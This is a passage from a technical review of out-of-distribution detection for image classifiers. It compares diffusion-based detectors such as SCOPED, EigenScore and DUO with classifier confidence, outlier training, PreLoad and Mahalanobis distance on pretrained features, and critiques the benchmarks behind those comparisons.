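On real images, the typical value of T depends on the dataset, the model and the noise level. Barkley and colleagues therefore compute T for a set of familiar images, fit a smooth curve to the distribution, and score each test image by how rare its value is, with rarer values scoring higher. They do this at a very low noise level, which keeps fine detail, and at a moderate one, which keeps mostly coarse structure. They then use the higher of the two scores.

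Computing the curvature exactly would require one calculation per pixel value. SCOPED estimates it by multiplying the denoiser's Jacobian by a random vector and taking the dot product of the result with that vector. On average, the off-diagonal entries cancel, leaving only the diagonal sum. One random vector is often enough, and using it takes about as much computation as one pass through the network, so the whole method takes the equivalent of about four passes per image.

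### Looking only at the most uncertain directions

Summing over all directions can hide the few that matter, which is why Spigler's curvature penalty stopped working in high dimensions. *EigenScore* (Shoushtari, Wang and colleagues, 2025) keeps only the directions with the most uncertainty.

The Jacobian times s² is the covariance matrix of the clean image given the noisy one. Its eigenvalues measure the uncertainty remaining along each of its main directions, and EigenScore adds up the three largest. In the two-point example, the largest eigenvalue is higher on average at the midpoint than at the real data, however many coordinates there are.

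The method finds these eigenvalues without computing the full Jacobian. It starts from random directions, nudges the noisy image forwards and backwards along each one, and divides the difference between the two outputs by the size of the nudge. This gives the Jacobian times that direction. The method then uses the result as the next direction and repeats the process. Each multiplication stretches the component with the largest eigenvalue most, so the direction gradually turns towards it. Keeping the directions at right angles to each other yields those with the second and third largest eigenvalues. The detector repeats this for several noise levels and 20 draws of noise, standardises the totals using familiar images, and adds them up.

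The paper's theoretical argument has a gap. It shows that, on OOD inputs, a denoiser trained on familiar data makes larger errors than one trained on the OOD data would. But a detector uses a single denoiser on both familiar and OOD inputs, and that denoiser's errors can be larger on either, as the decomposition of the error gap showed. For Gaussian data, the ideal denoiser's Jacobian is the same for every input, so its eigenvalues can't distinguish familiar inputs from OOD ones.

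Shoushtari and colleagues also state that every eigenvalue approaches s² at very high noise. This can't be true of the two-point data, whose variance never exceeds 1. Javid and colleagues give the correct limit, the covariance of the training data. The practical advice to avoid very high noise still holds, because all inputs get the same value under either limit.

The case for EigenScore is therefore mainly empirical. With the same settings on 12 dataset pairs, its AUROC averaged 0.834, compared with 0.652 for the denoiser's squared error.

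### Measuring sensitivity inside the network

DUO adds a second signal to the reconstruction error. It measures how the activations of a layer inside the denoiser respond to small changes, rather than how the denoiser's output responds.

Javid and colleagues give a small example in which a feature's sensitivity to changes in the input helps identify OOD inputs. The feature equals x for familiar inputs between 0 and 1, and 2(x − 2) for OOD inputs between 2 and 2.5. Inputs of 0.6 and 2.3 both produce a feature value of 0.6, so nothing computed from that value alone can separate them. But raising each input by 0.01 raises the feature by 0.01 in the first case and 0.02 in the second. Sensitivity can therefore separate some inputs whose features overlap completely, but only if the network responds differently to small changes in them.

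They measure sensitivity before the output because later layers can weaken or cancel it. In their two-sheet model, where the OOD data lie halfway between two sheets of familiar data, they construct a nearly ideal denoiser whose output is less sensitive on the OOD data than on familiar data, while an internal feature is more sensitive. Similarly, in trained networks, the decoder's middle layers usually gave better detection than the earliest layers or the output.

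For each test image, DUO works as follows:

1. It adds noise at five levels, denoises each version once, and records the squared errors.
2. At three of those levels, it nudges the noisy image forwards and backwards in 32 random directions and records how the chosen layer's activations change.
3. It finds the directions in which the activations change most and adds up the three largest squared responses.
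4. It standardises both signals using familiar images and takes a weighted average.

The nudges take 3 × 32 × 2 = 192 passes through the network and the reconstructions take five, for a total of 197.

Choosing the layer and the weights is difficult without OOD examples. DUO substitutes familiar images turned on their side or upside down, and picks the layer whose sensitivity best separates them from upright ones. It keeps the three noise levels at which sensitivity varies least, relative to its average, across familiar images. It also uses the rotated and flipped images to set the reconstruction error's weight, which ranges from 21% for CIFAR-10 to 51% for CelebA.

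Combining two signals improves detection if both tend to be higher on OOD inputs and they don't rise and fall together on familiar ones. Suppose two independent signals each have a bell-shaped distribution that shifts up by one standard deviation on OOD inputs. Either signal alone gives an AUROC of 0.76, and their average gives 0.84.

### The 12-pair benchmark

Javid and colleagues compared detectors on four image datasets, using each in turn as the familiar data and the other three as OOD data. The table shows the AUROCs for the four methods described here. "Multi-level reconstruction" is Graham and colleagues' method.

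| Familiar data | OOD data | Multi-level reconstruction | SCOPED | EigenScore | DUO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.922 | 0.892 | 0.965 | 1.000 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-100 | 0.928 | 0.881 | 0.944 | 1.000 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.992 | 0.877 | 0.888 | 1.000 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.963 | 0.800 | 0.992 | 0.995 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-100 | 0.972 | 0.780 | 0.982 | 0.994 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.996 | 0.932 | 0.994 | 0.996 |
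| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.618 | 0.553 | 0.880 | 0.876 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.944 | 0.658 | 0.810 | 0.986 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.642 | 0.850 | 0.873 | 0.872 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.462 | 0.446 | 0.642 | 0.657 |
| CIFAR-100 | CelebA | 0.496 | 0.821 | 0.427 | 0.544 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.870 | 0.582 | 0.661 | 0.839 |
| **Average** | | 0.817 | 0.756 | 0.838 | 0.897 |

DUO has the best average, but difficulty varies widely between datasets. DUO is almost perfect when the familiar data are faces or house numbers, but its average falls to 0.911 for CIFAR-10 and 0.680 for CIFAR-100, the most varied of the four. Small differences in the table mean little, because each test used only 500 familiar and 500 OOD images. At that sample size, an AUROC of 0.65 has a standard error of about 0.017 from sampling alone, which is larger than DUO's lead over EigenScore in the test of CIFAR-100 against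 CIFAR-10.

Most of DUO's performance comes from its sensitivity signal, which averaged 0.856 when used alone, compared with 0.704 for reconstruction error alone. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and SVHN as the OOD data, sensitivity scored 0.988, while reconstruction error scored 0.148, far worse than guessing, even though it combined five noise levels. Replacing the three largest responses with the sum of all 32 lowered DUO's average from 0.897 to 0.862, which supports concentrating on a few directions.

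The combination can also do worse than reconstruction error alone. With CIFAR-100 against CelebA, DUO scored 0.544 and reconstruction error scored 0.697, because the weight given to reconstruction, chosen using the rotated and flipped images, was too low. Choosing the layer and noise levels using one real OOD dataset raised the overall average to 0.920.

DUO's advantage was larger in some tests outside the benchmark. With high-resolution human faces as the familiar data, its AUROC for detecting animal faces was 0.999, while EigenScore's was 0.532. With ImageNet photographs shrunk to 64×64 pixels as the familiar data, DUO scored 0.952 on SVHN, while multi-level reconstruction scored 0.208.

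The methods also differ greatly in how much computation they need. Javid and colleagues measured the time taken to process single images on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor. They didn't time SCOPED, so its figure comes from Barkley and colleagues.

| Method | Passes through the network | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-level reconstruction | 350 | 3.62 |
| SCOPED | about 4 | not timed |
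| EigenScore | 7,000 | 9.48 |
| DUO | 197 | 0.28 |

DUO is fast for its number of passes because the nudges are independent and can run in parallel. At 0.28 seconds each, a million images would still take about 78 hours if processed one by one. Computing a classifier's confidence takes one pass, which the user needs anyway to get a label.

### How far can the benchmark be trusted?

DUO and EigenScore aren't independent. Shirin Shoushtari is the first author of EigenScore and co-wrote DUO, which follows EigenScore's test procedure. The two papers report identical figures for multi-level reconstruction, so these count as one set of measurements.

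EigenScore's average AUROC on these 12 pairs was 0.869 in its own paper and 0.838 in DUO's. Shoushtari and colleagues got the higher figure by choosing the noise levels for each pair using 500 OOD validation images, which a real user wouldn't have. On CIFAR-100 against CelebA, this choice raised the AUROC from 0.448 to 0.700.

SCOPED's two averages differ more, at 0.892 in its own paper and 0.756 in DUO's. About a third of the gap arises because Barkley and colleagues left out the three pairs with CIFAR-100 as the familiar data. On the other nine pairs, the DUO paper's figures average 0.803.

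Differences in training data probably explain some of the rest. Barkley and colleagues used a single model trained on CelebA faces for every pair, even when the familiar images were house numbers, whereas the DUO comparison apparently used a model trained on each familiar dataset. Training on the wrong dataset can work because SCOPED only needs familiar and unfamiliar images to produce different values of T. But for the three pairs with CelebA as the familiar data, both comparisons used models trained on faces, and SCOPED still averaged 0.960 in one and 0.883 in the other, so the network or the image processing must matter too.

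SCOPED's results also depend heavily on the noise level, and no single level was best for every kind of unfamiliar image. Using only the moderate level gave an average AUROC of 0.884 with half the computation, while picking the best level for each pair of datasets in hindsight gave 0.944. For CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, picking the level in hindsight raised the AUROC from 0.477 to 0.768.

*Geometry over Density* (Li, Qin and colleagues, 2026) takes the reuse of one model further. Its detector needs only about 100 familiar images for each new task and no further training. It measures how large the model's noise predictions are across noise levels and how much they change from one level to the next, then compares these two numbers with those of the familiar images. It averaged 0.937 on another set of 12 pairs, which includes texture photographs but never uses CIFAR-100 as the familiar data.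 It scored 0.547 on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100.

Their paper also casts doubt on one of the figures in the benchmark table. For multi-level reconstruction on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, Li, Qin and colleagues report 0.085, Barkley and colleagues reproduce an earlier figure of 0.390, and the DUO paper reports 0.944. If both models were trained on CIFAR-10, as it appears, training data can't explain the gap between the highest and lowest figures. The implementations must differ, perhaps in whether they compare pixels or use a measure closer to human perception, and such details affect how reliable the rankings of detectors on this benchmark are.

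### Is a classifier's own confidence just as good?

The networks that Hein and colleagues trained for their 2018 paper provide an easy comparison for six of the pairs. The classifier column gives the AUROC for ordinary softmax confidence, with no special defence.

| Familiar data | OOD data | Classifier confidence | DUO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.856 | 0.876 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.718 | 0.657 |
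| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.850 | 0.986 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.710 | 0.839 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.938 | 0.995 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-100 | 0.935 | 0.994 |

The studies used different networks and test images, so only large differences between their results are informative. DUO is clearly better when one of the datasets is house numbers, but when both are everyday photographs, it is about equal with one as the training set and worse with the other.

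Over the six pairs, classifier confidence averages 0.835 and the diffusion method DUO averages 0.891. The other three diffusion methods average 0.828 (EigenScore), 0.805 (multi-level reconstruction) and 0.637 (SCOPED), all below the confidence score that the classifier already provides. The comparison may favour the diffusion models, because more accurate classifiers tend to be better at detecting unfamiliar classes, and the classifiers used here mislabelled 8.87% of test images on CIFAR-10 and 31.97% on CIFAR-100.

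The classifier had an advantage in these tests because it was trained with labels, while the diffusion models were trained without them. This advantage matters most for near-OOD images.

### Why near-OOD inputs are hard without labels

Whether an image is out-of-distribution for a classifier can depend on the labels alone. CIFAR-10 has a class for dogs but none for wolves, so a photograph of a wolf is out-of-distribution. If someone relabelled the same training photographs as "animal" or "vehicle", the wolf would have a correct label. A diffusion model trained on the photographs without labels would give the wolf the same score in both cases, so a detector based on that score would be wrong in one of them.

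The training loss also does little to make the diffusion model represent the differences that define classes. It measures error in pixels, and a wolf differs from a dog in few pixels. Much of what the model learns, such as how edges continue and how fur looks, applies equally well to unfamiliar animals. Training on class labels makes a classifier emphasise the features that separate the known classes, and some of those features also help distinguish new ones.

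Variety in the familiar data makes the problem worse. CIFAR-100 includes pickup trucks and many kinds of animal, so little in CIFAR-10 looks unusual by comparison. Javid and colleagues saw the same effect in recordings of simulated robots. When the familiar data covered all of a controller's learning up to a medium level of skill, DUO scored only 0.51 to 0.58 at detecting recordings from the medium-level controller. Those recordings resemble part of the familiar data, so they are hard to detect.

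Some near-OOD results look better than this for the wrong reason. A detector called DiffPath scored 0.993 on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, and 0.995 with CIFAR-100. It scored only 0.554 and 0.475 when the two CIFAR datasets were tested against each other. The objects pictured seem unlikely to explain such a large gap, since all these datasets contain everyday photographs. DiffPath may be responding to how the images were shrunk, which Barkley and colleagues tried to prevent in their own tests by making both datasets in each pair equally blurred. DUO also did better on TinyImageNet than on the CIFAR pairs, so its near-OOD average of 0.835 may somewhat overstate its performance.

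### Would a diffusion detector stop confident mistakes?

A diffusion detector could directly replace Spigler's gate, and the system would withhold the classifier's label whenever the detector's score was too high. But the papers on SCOPED, EigenScore and DUO test only detection, and don't measure how many confident errors a classifier would still make with the detector in place.

We can't tell from an AUROC whether diffusion models make better detectors. Even with DUO's AUROC of 0.876 on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, a threshold that accepts 95% of CIFAR-10 images would also accept about half of the CIFAR-100 images if the scores for both datasets followed bell curves of equal width. With real scores, the share can be higher. Hein and colleagues' classifier had an AUROC of 0.856 on the same pair and accepted 71.5% of the CIFAR-100 images.

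The result also depends on whether the detector and the classifier fail on the same images. Suppose the detector accepts 50% of a set of OOD images and the classifier is confident about 40% of the same set. If these failures are independent, 20% of the images get through with a confident label. That share rises to 40%, the same as with no detector, if the detector accepts every image the classifier is confident about, and falls to zero if it rejects all of them.

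There is some reason to hope for the better outcomes, because a diffusion model has to keep details that a classifier can discard. But a wolf that looks like a dog is more likely to get past both models. Inputs built by optimisation are a separate risk. The EigenScore and DUO papers report no attacks on their detectors, and Spigler's gate rejected every such input only until the optimisation was also set up to get past the gate.

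## What works without a denoiser?

Several remedies that need no denoiser change the classifier's training or its last layer, or apply a simple score to features from a large pretrained network. Training on noise or unrelated photographs handles many of the easy cases and adds almost no computation when the classifier is used. The best near-OOD results come from the features of large pretrained networks, where a simple distance measure detects unfamiliar images as well as a diffusion model trained on the same features.

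### Training for low confidence on noise

Hein and colleagues proposed two training methods in the same paper as their scaling theorem. The simpler one, confidence enhancing data augmentation (CEDA), adds noise images to the training data and penalises the network for being confident about them. It minimises

(1/N) Σ_i −log p_{y_i}(x_i) + λ E_z[ max_k log p_k(z) ]

The first term is the usual cross-entropy loss on the N labelled images. In the second, z is a random noise image and max_k log p_k(z) is the logarithm of the network's confidence, which is lowest when all K classes have probability 1/K. Hein and colleagues set λ to 1, so half of every batch was noise.

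Half of the noise images were training images with their pixels shuffled, and the other half had random pixel values. Blurring each image and then stretching its contrast back to the full range gave the noise some of the smooth patches found in real pictures.

A network can give low confidence to every noise image it trains on and still be confident about slightly different ones. Adversarial confidence enhancing training (ACET) therefore penalises the highest confidence anywhere near each noise image:

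E_z[ max_{‖u − z‖∞ ≤ 0.3} max_k log p_k(u) ]

The limit keeps each pixel of u within 0.3 of the corresponding pixel of z, on a scale from 0 to 1. Finding the exact maximum is impractical, so ACET takes 40 small steps that raise the confidence and trains on the resulting image.

The table gives mean confidence on unfamiliar images. "Optimised noise" is new noise that Hein and colleagues changed over 200 steps, within the same limit, to raise the confidence.

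| Trained on | Tested on | Plain | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | 0.654 | 0.373 | 0.239 |
| MNIST | Handwritten letters | 0.821 | 0.787 | 0.752 |
| MNIST | Optimised noise | 1.000 | 0.102 | 0.162 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.732 | 0.551 | 0.435 |
| SVHN | Classrooms | 0.722 | 0.364 | 0.148 |
| SVHN | Optimised noise | 1.000 | 0.946 | 0.101 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
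| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |
| CIFAR-10 | Classrooms | 0.738 | 0.735 | 0.745 |
| CIFAR-10 | Optimised noise | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.570 | 0.290 | 0.234 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.560 | 0.547 | 0.530 |
| CIFAR-100 | Classrooms | 0.592 | 0.581 | 0.554 |
| CIFAR-100 | Optimised noise | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.013 |

Both methods reduced confidence on ordinary noise to the minimum. Confidence on familiar images hardly changed, and no test error rose by more than 0.8 percentage points.

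Both methods also cut confidence on some real images that look nothing like the familiar ones, even though the networks had never trained on such images. They barely helped when the unfamiliar images were structured like the familiar ones. For the CIFAR-10 network, ACET lowered mean confidence on house numbers from 0.800 to 0.263, but it was still 0.764 on CIFAR-100. AUROC rose from 0.850 to 0.981 for house numbers but fell from 0.856 to 0.852 for CIFAR-100.

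ACET's result is still strong for a method that needs no extra passes through a network. On the six dataset pairs used earlier to compare the diffusion detector DUO with plain classifier confidence, its AUROC averages 0.902, slightly above DUO's 0.891.

ACET's results on optimised noise are less general than they look, because the test used the same kind of noise and the same limit on changes as the training. When the search started from real CIFAR-10 photographs, the ACET network's mean confidence on the altered images was 0.633. Its AUROC for telling them from unaltered photographs was 0.512, which is close to the 0.5 expected from guessing but still higher than the plain network's 0.034.

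Tang and colleagues reran ACET on CIFAR-10 and got a very different result for house numbers, where mean confidence fell only from 84% to 82%. The two studies used different networks and perhaps different training noise. Tang's ACET network did give the minimum confidence to uniform noise and to optimised noise, so the training had worked on the images it targeted, but low confidence on noise doesn't reliably carry over to real pictures.

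### What happens to the scaling problem?

An ACET network is a ReLU network, so the scaling theorem still applies to it. Hein and colleagues repeated their scaling test to see how much brighter a noise image had to be before the network reached 99.9% confidence.

| Training data | Median factor, plain | Median factor, ACET | Above 95% after clipping, plain | Above 95% after clipping, ACET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
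| MNIST | 1.5 | 3.0 × 10¹⁵ | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| SVHN | 28.1 | 49.8 | 99.9% | 50.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.1 | 45.3 | 99.9% | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.9 | 9.9 | 99.8% | 0.0% |

With ACET, overconfidence on MNIST remains only in theory, because it requires multiplying pixel values by a quadrillion, which no camera or scanner would do. On CIFAR-100, ACET didn't change the scaling factor needed for high confidence, yet none of the clipped images reached it. ACET trains on images within the valid pixel range, and its effect outside that range seems largely accidental.

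### Training on real or generated outliers

Noise images lack the edges, textures and objects of photographs. Outlier Exposure, which Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich introduced in 2018, instead trains the network to give every class the same probability on a large collection of unrelated real images. The survey *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025) says that methods trained on outliers generally do better than methods trained without them, because they have more information.

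When Rashid and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with Outlier Exposure, using 300,000 random images as outliers, the share of house numbers that got past the standard threshold (FPR@95) fell from 42.1% to 2.7%. For CIFAR-100, it fell from 58.8% to 33.4%, whereas noise training had made almost no difference on that pair. But training on real outliers doesn't prevent overconfidence on every kind of input. In Tang and colleagues' tests, a CIFAR-10 network trained with Outlier Exposure had a mean confidence of 10% on one kind of ordinary noise but 91% on optimised noise.

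Other methods generate outliers from the training data, which avoids having to collect them. Tang and colleagues' method tries to make images that lie between the known classes:

1. An ordinary autoencoder compresses each training image to a code, a list of 256 numbers.
2. The method divides the space of codes into cells, one per training image. A point z goes to the image i with the largest y_i · z + h_i, where y_i is the image's code and h_i is an adjustable constant. The method tunes these constants until every cell holds an equal share of randomly drawn points.
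3. It compares images in neighbouring cells by the angle between their codes and keeps the 10% of cell boundaries with the largest angles.
4. For each of these boundaries, it blends the two images' codes and decodes the result into a new image.

The division into cells solves an optimal transport problem, which is to move one distribution onto another with the least total movement. Here the method moves an even spread of points onto the training codes. At a boundary between cells, a tiny step changes which image a point goes to, and a large angle means the two images have very different codes.

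The blend depends on where a random point z lies. If z is twice as far from one cell's centre as from the other's, the farther cell's code gets a weight of 1/3 and the nearer cell's code gets 2/3. In Tang and colleagues' tests, blending codes without choosing boundaries this way left confidence on unfamiliar images substantially higher.

Half of each training batch consists of these generated images, and the network minimises the following loss on them:

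−(1/K) Σ_k log p_k

The paper prints this formula without the minus sign, which would reward the opposite behaviour. With ten classes, the loss is 2.30 when every class gets 0.1, and 4.15 when one class gets 0.91 and the others get 0.01 each.

The results on small images were impressive but uneven. The CIFAR-10 network's mean confidence fell from 84.2% to 13.2% on house numbers, close to the 10% minimum, and from 86.0% to 64.8% on CIFAR-100. An MNIST network's mean confidence on handwritten letters fell from 82.2% to 50.0%. But the mean confidence of a network trained on CIFAR-100 rose from 56.3% to 61.9% on CIFAR-10.

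Tang and colleagues report that test error rose from 5.79% to 7.52% on CIFAR-10 and from 23.03% to 27.73% on CIFAR-100 with their method, although they say it doesn't sacrifice accuracy. The paper also gives the CIFAR-100 network an expected calibration error of 6.9 points, but the true figure must be at least 11.6, because the network's average confidence on familiar images was 83.9% and its accuracy was 72.3%.

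On ImageNet, the method lowered mean confidence on all five unfamiliar collections, in one case from 46.5% to 38.8%, but this hardly improved detection. The false positive rate fell by 0.4 to 3.6 points on four collections and rose slightly on the fifth. Test error increased from 23.9% to 26.4%.

### An extra class that wins far from the data

An ordinary "none of these" class can lose to the known classes far from the data, because its logit grows at the same rate as theirs. Rashid and colleagues fix this by squaring the features. In their method, PreLoad, the logit of the extra class is

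z_{K+1} = Σ_i w_i G_i(x)² + b

where G_i(x) is the i-th feature and every weight w_i is positive. The known classes keep their ordinary logits.

To see why the extra class wins, let L be the length of the feature vector and w_min the smallest of the positive weights. The extra logit is at least w_min L² + b. The logit of a known class c is at most ‖w_c‖L + b_c, where w_c is its weight vector and b_c its constant. The extra class therefore leads by at least

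w_min L² − ‖w_c‖L + (b − b_c)

As L grows, the squared term outgrows the others and the probability of the extra class tends to 1. In a ReLU network, this happens along any ray on which at least one feature keeps growing. If the features stop growing, the logits stay bounded, so no known class can approach a probability of 1.

The guarantee doesn't set the point at which the extra class starts to win. Suppose there is one feature, g, and the known class has a logit of 5g while the extra class has a logit of 0.01g² − 10. At g = 10, the known class leads by 59, and the extra class wins only once g exceeds about 502. Rashid and colleagues therefore also train the extra class on the 300,000 random images, so that it learns to win on realistic inputs.

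The table shows false positive rates at the usual threshold. "Scaled noise" is noise with its pixel values multiplied by 10,000, and "shifted noise" is noise moved a distance of 10,000 in a random direction. Every method except the plain network was trained on the same outliers.

| Trained on | Unfamiliar inputs | Plain | Outlier Exposure | Ordinary extra class | PreLoad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
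| MNIST | Handwritten letters | 32.1% | 27.4% | 17.0% | 29.7% |
| MNIST | Shifted noise | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 42.1% | 2.7% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 58.8% | 33.4% | 26.5% | 27.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Scaled noise | 100% | 100% | 20% | 0% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 71.0% | 60.2% | 21.9% | 19.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 79.2% | 80.7% | 79.4% | 80.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | Scaled noise | 100% | 100% | 20% | 0% |

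PreLoad rejected all the far-away inputs, as the theory predicts, but the ordinary extra class was unreliable. Its 20% is an average over five training runs, and the reported error of 20 points is exactly what one complete failure and four perfect runs would give.

On real images, squaring the features made little difference. The ordinary extra class did about as well as PreLoad on photographs and better on handwritten letters, so most of the improvement over a plain network came from training an extra class on outliers. The guarantee is useful for data without natural limits but adds little for a photo classifier.

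Neither version helped a CIFAR-100 network reject CIFAR-10 images. This fits Li and colleagues' argument that training on outliers doesn't remove the underlying mismatch between classifying images and detecting unfamiliar ones. The network learns to separate familiar images from the outliers used in training, but a new kind of image may resemble the familiar ones more closely than any of those outliers do.

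*Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know* describes an older method with a guarantee. It fits separate density models to the familiar data and the outliers, and trains them jointly with the classifier. This can make the classifier much less accurate. When Tang and colleagues used noise as the outliers, test error on CIFAR-100 rose from 23.0% to 50.7%. With a large collection of real images as the outliers, it was 23.8%.

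### Uncertainty about the last layer's weights

Training normally produces one value for each weight. An approximate Bayesian last layer replaces the last layer's weights with a Gaussian distribution centred on the trained values, and averages the predictions over that distribution. The rest of the network stays the same.

The effect is easiest to calculate with two classes. Let the logit be w · z, where z is the feature vector and the weights w have mean μ and covariance Σ. The logit is then Gaussian with mean μ · z and variance zᵀΣz. Far out along a ray, the features of a ReLU network keep nearly the same direction and grow in length, so the mean and standard deviation of the logit grow at the same rate.

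Once the features are long enough, almost every draw of the weights gives a probability very close to 0 or 1. The average prediction therefore approaches the share of draws with a positive logit:

p → Φ( μ · g / √(gᵀΣg) )

Here g is the direction in which the features grow and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian. The limit is below 1 if gᵀΣg is above zero. To guarantee this for every g, the weights must be uncertain in every direction, so Σ can't have a zero eigenvalue. If s is the weights' smallest standard deviation in any direction, the limit is at most Φ(‖μ‖/s).

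This bound may be too weak to help. It is 0.84 when ‖μ‖/s is 1, but 0.9987 when the ratio is 3. More training data usually makes the weights less uncertain, which reduces s and raises the bound.

Rashid and colleagues similarly object that Bayesian networks aren't guaranteed to reach the ideal confidence far from the data. They add that the infinite-feature extension by Kristiadi and colleagues is designed mainly for far-away inputs, with nearby ones a secondary concern. A Bayesian last layer also can't solve feature overlap, because it works only from the features.

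### A simple distance on pretrained features

Near-OOD detection improved much more when researchers changed the features. Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, used DINOv3, a family of vision transformers pretrained without labels. They kept the networks fixed and computed the average μ and covariance Σ of the features of familiar images, ignoring their classes. The detection score is the squared Mahalanobis distance

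S(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

The score takes one pass through the network, plus a small matrix calculation.

For comparison, ReSCOPED trains a small diffusion model on the same features and applies the ratio from SCOPED, an earlier detector by the same group. This comparison directly tests whether denoising adds anything once the features are good.

The table compares AUROCs with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data. The first two rows come from Hein and colleagues, and the DUO figures come from the DUO paper.

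| Method | Against SVHN | Against CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain classifier confidence | 0.850 | 0.856 |
| ACET | 0.981 | 0.852 |
| DUO (diffusion model on images) | 0.986 | 0.876 |
| Mahalanobis distance, DINOv3-L | 0.983 | 0.970 |
| ReSCOPED, DINOv3-L | 0.969 | 0.969 |

The distance and the diffusion model score almost the same on CIFAR-100, and both score much higher than the methods trained only on CIFAR-10. In the reverse test, with CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, ReSCOPED scored 0.943, compared with 0.657 for DUO.

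The harder tests used 200 ImageNet classes as the familiar data and two near-OOD collections, SSB-hard and NINCO, as the unfamiliar data. With the smallest DINOv3 network, the distance averaged 0.707 and ReSCOPED 0.614. ReSCOPED did better with the middle-sized network, averaging 0.834 against 0.797 for the distance. With the largest network tested, the scores were close, at 0.887 for the distance and 0.882 for ReSCOPED. They were also close on CLINC150, a set of text queries that includes requests outside the known categories. Using features from the language model Qwen3-4B, the distance scored 0.903 and ReSCOPED 0.900.

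A good scoring method can't make up for poor features. Rashid and colleagues fitted a mixture of Gaussians to the features of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, and the mixture wrongly accepted 71.0% of CIFAR-100 images, compared with 58.8% when using only the network's confidence.

The comparison with DUO is uneven in one respect, because the roughly 1.7 billion images used to pretrain the largest DINOv3 model almost certainly include many of the objects in CIFAR-100. These objects are new to the CIFAR-10 classifier but not to the network that computes the features. This doesn't matter if the aim is to stop a classifier from mislabelling them, but it makes the test a poor guide to performance on images that are also new to the pretrained network, such as those from a new kind of microscope.

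### Where do near-OOD inputs stand now?

Three benchmarks from 2026 compare ordinary classifiers, but none includes networks trained on outliers, so they don't show whether outlier training would still help when the features come from a large pretrained network.

Distances in feature space do well in these and other recent comparisons. In Müller and Hein's tests, Mahalanobis distance on length-normalised features was the best method for 30 of 44 ImageNet networks, and a variant was best for another six. Rozumnyi and colleagues found that methods from this family did best on their mislabelled ImageNet images for six of eight networks. But no method wins everywhere, and with EVA02-L, their most accurate classifier, the best choice was different for different collections:

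| Unfamiliar images | Best method | Wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|
| NINCO | Normalised Mahalanobis distance | 16.9% |
| ImageNet-OOD | NECO | 18.8% |
| SSB-hard | ViM | 33.1% |
| Mislabelled ImageNet images | Normalised Mahalanobis distance | 65.0% |

NECO scores an input by the geometry of its features, and ViM combines features with logits. These rates make the methods look somewhat better than they are because Rozumnyi and colleagues picked the best of 21 methods for each collection after seeing the results.

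Better ordinary training doesn't dependably improve detection either. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of the same ImageNet network, ResNet-50, each trained differently. Detection improved with accuracy up to the level of the standard network, about 76%, then declined slightly as newer training methods raised accuracy further. Some of those methods, such as blending pairs of training images, compress the network's features, so that those of familiar and unfamiliar images overlap more. Earlier studies that found a steady benefit from accuracy had mostly compared different architectures, so larger and better networks may explain much of that benefit.

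Changing the classification loss doesn't seem to help much. *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification* (Genç, Özdemir and Akbaş, 2026) compared cross-entropy with three alternatives, including losses that directly pull images of the same class together. Cross-entropy gave the most consistent results on both near-OOD and far-OOD images. The study used a small network, ResNet-18, and paired each loss with its own detection score, so the result applies to those combinations.

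*BootOOD* (2025) reports that methods that score images using a finished classifier have stopped improving on unfamiliar images that closely resemble the known classes. Rozumnyi and colleagues' experiments with models that match images to text suggest that much of the problem is missing information about the unfamiliar classes. They gave each model the names of the 1,000 known classes and a list of other things, then scored each image by the share of its total similarity that went to the known names.

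The choice of other names made a large difference. With a general list of dictionary words, the false positive rate averaged 74.6% across eight models. With 20 close relatives of each known class, suggested by a language model, the average fell to 58.6%. With the correct names of the unfamiliar objects, it fell to 13.8%, and the best model wrongly accepted only 6.0%. The models' features could therefore separate most of these images, but only with a list of names that nobody would have in advance.
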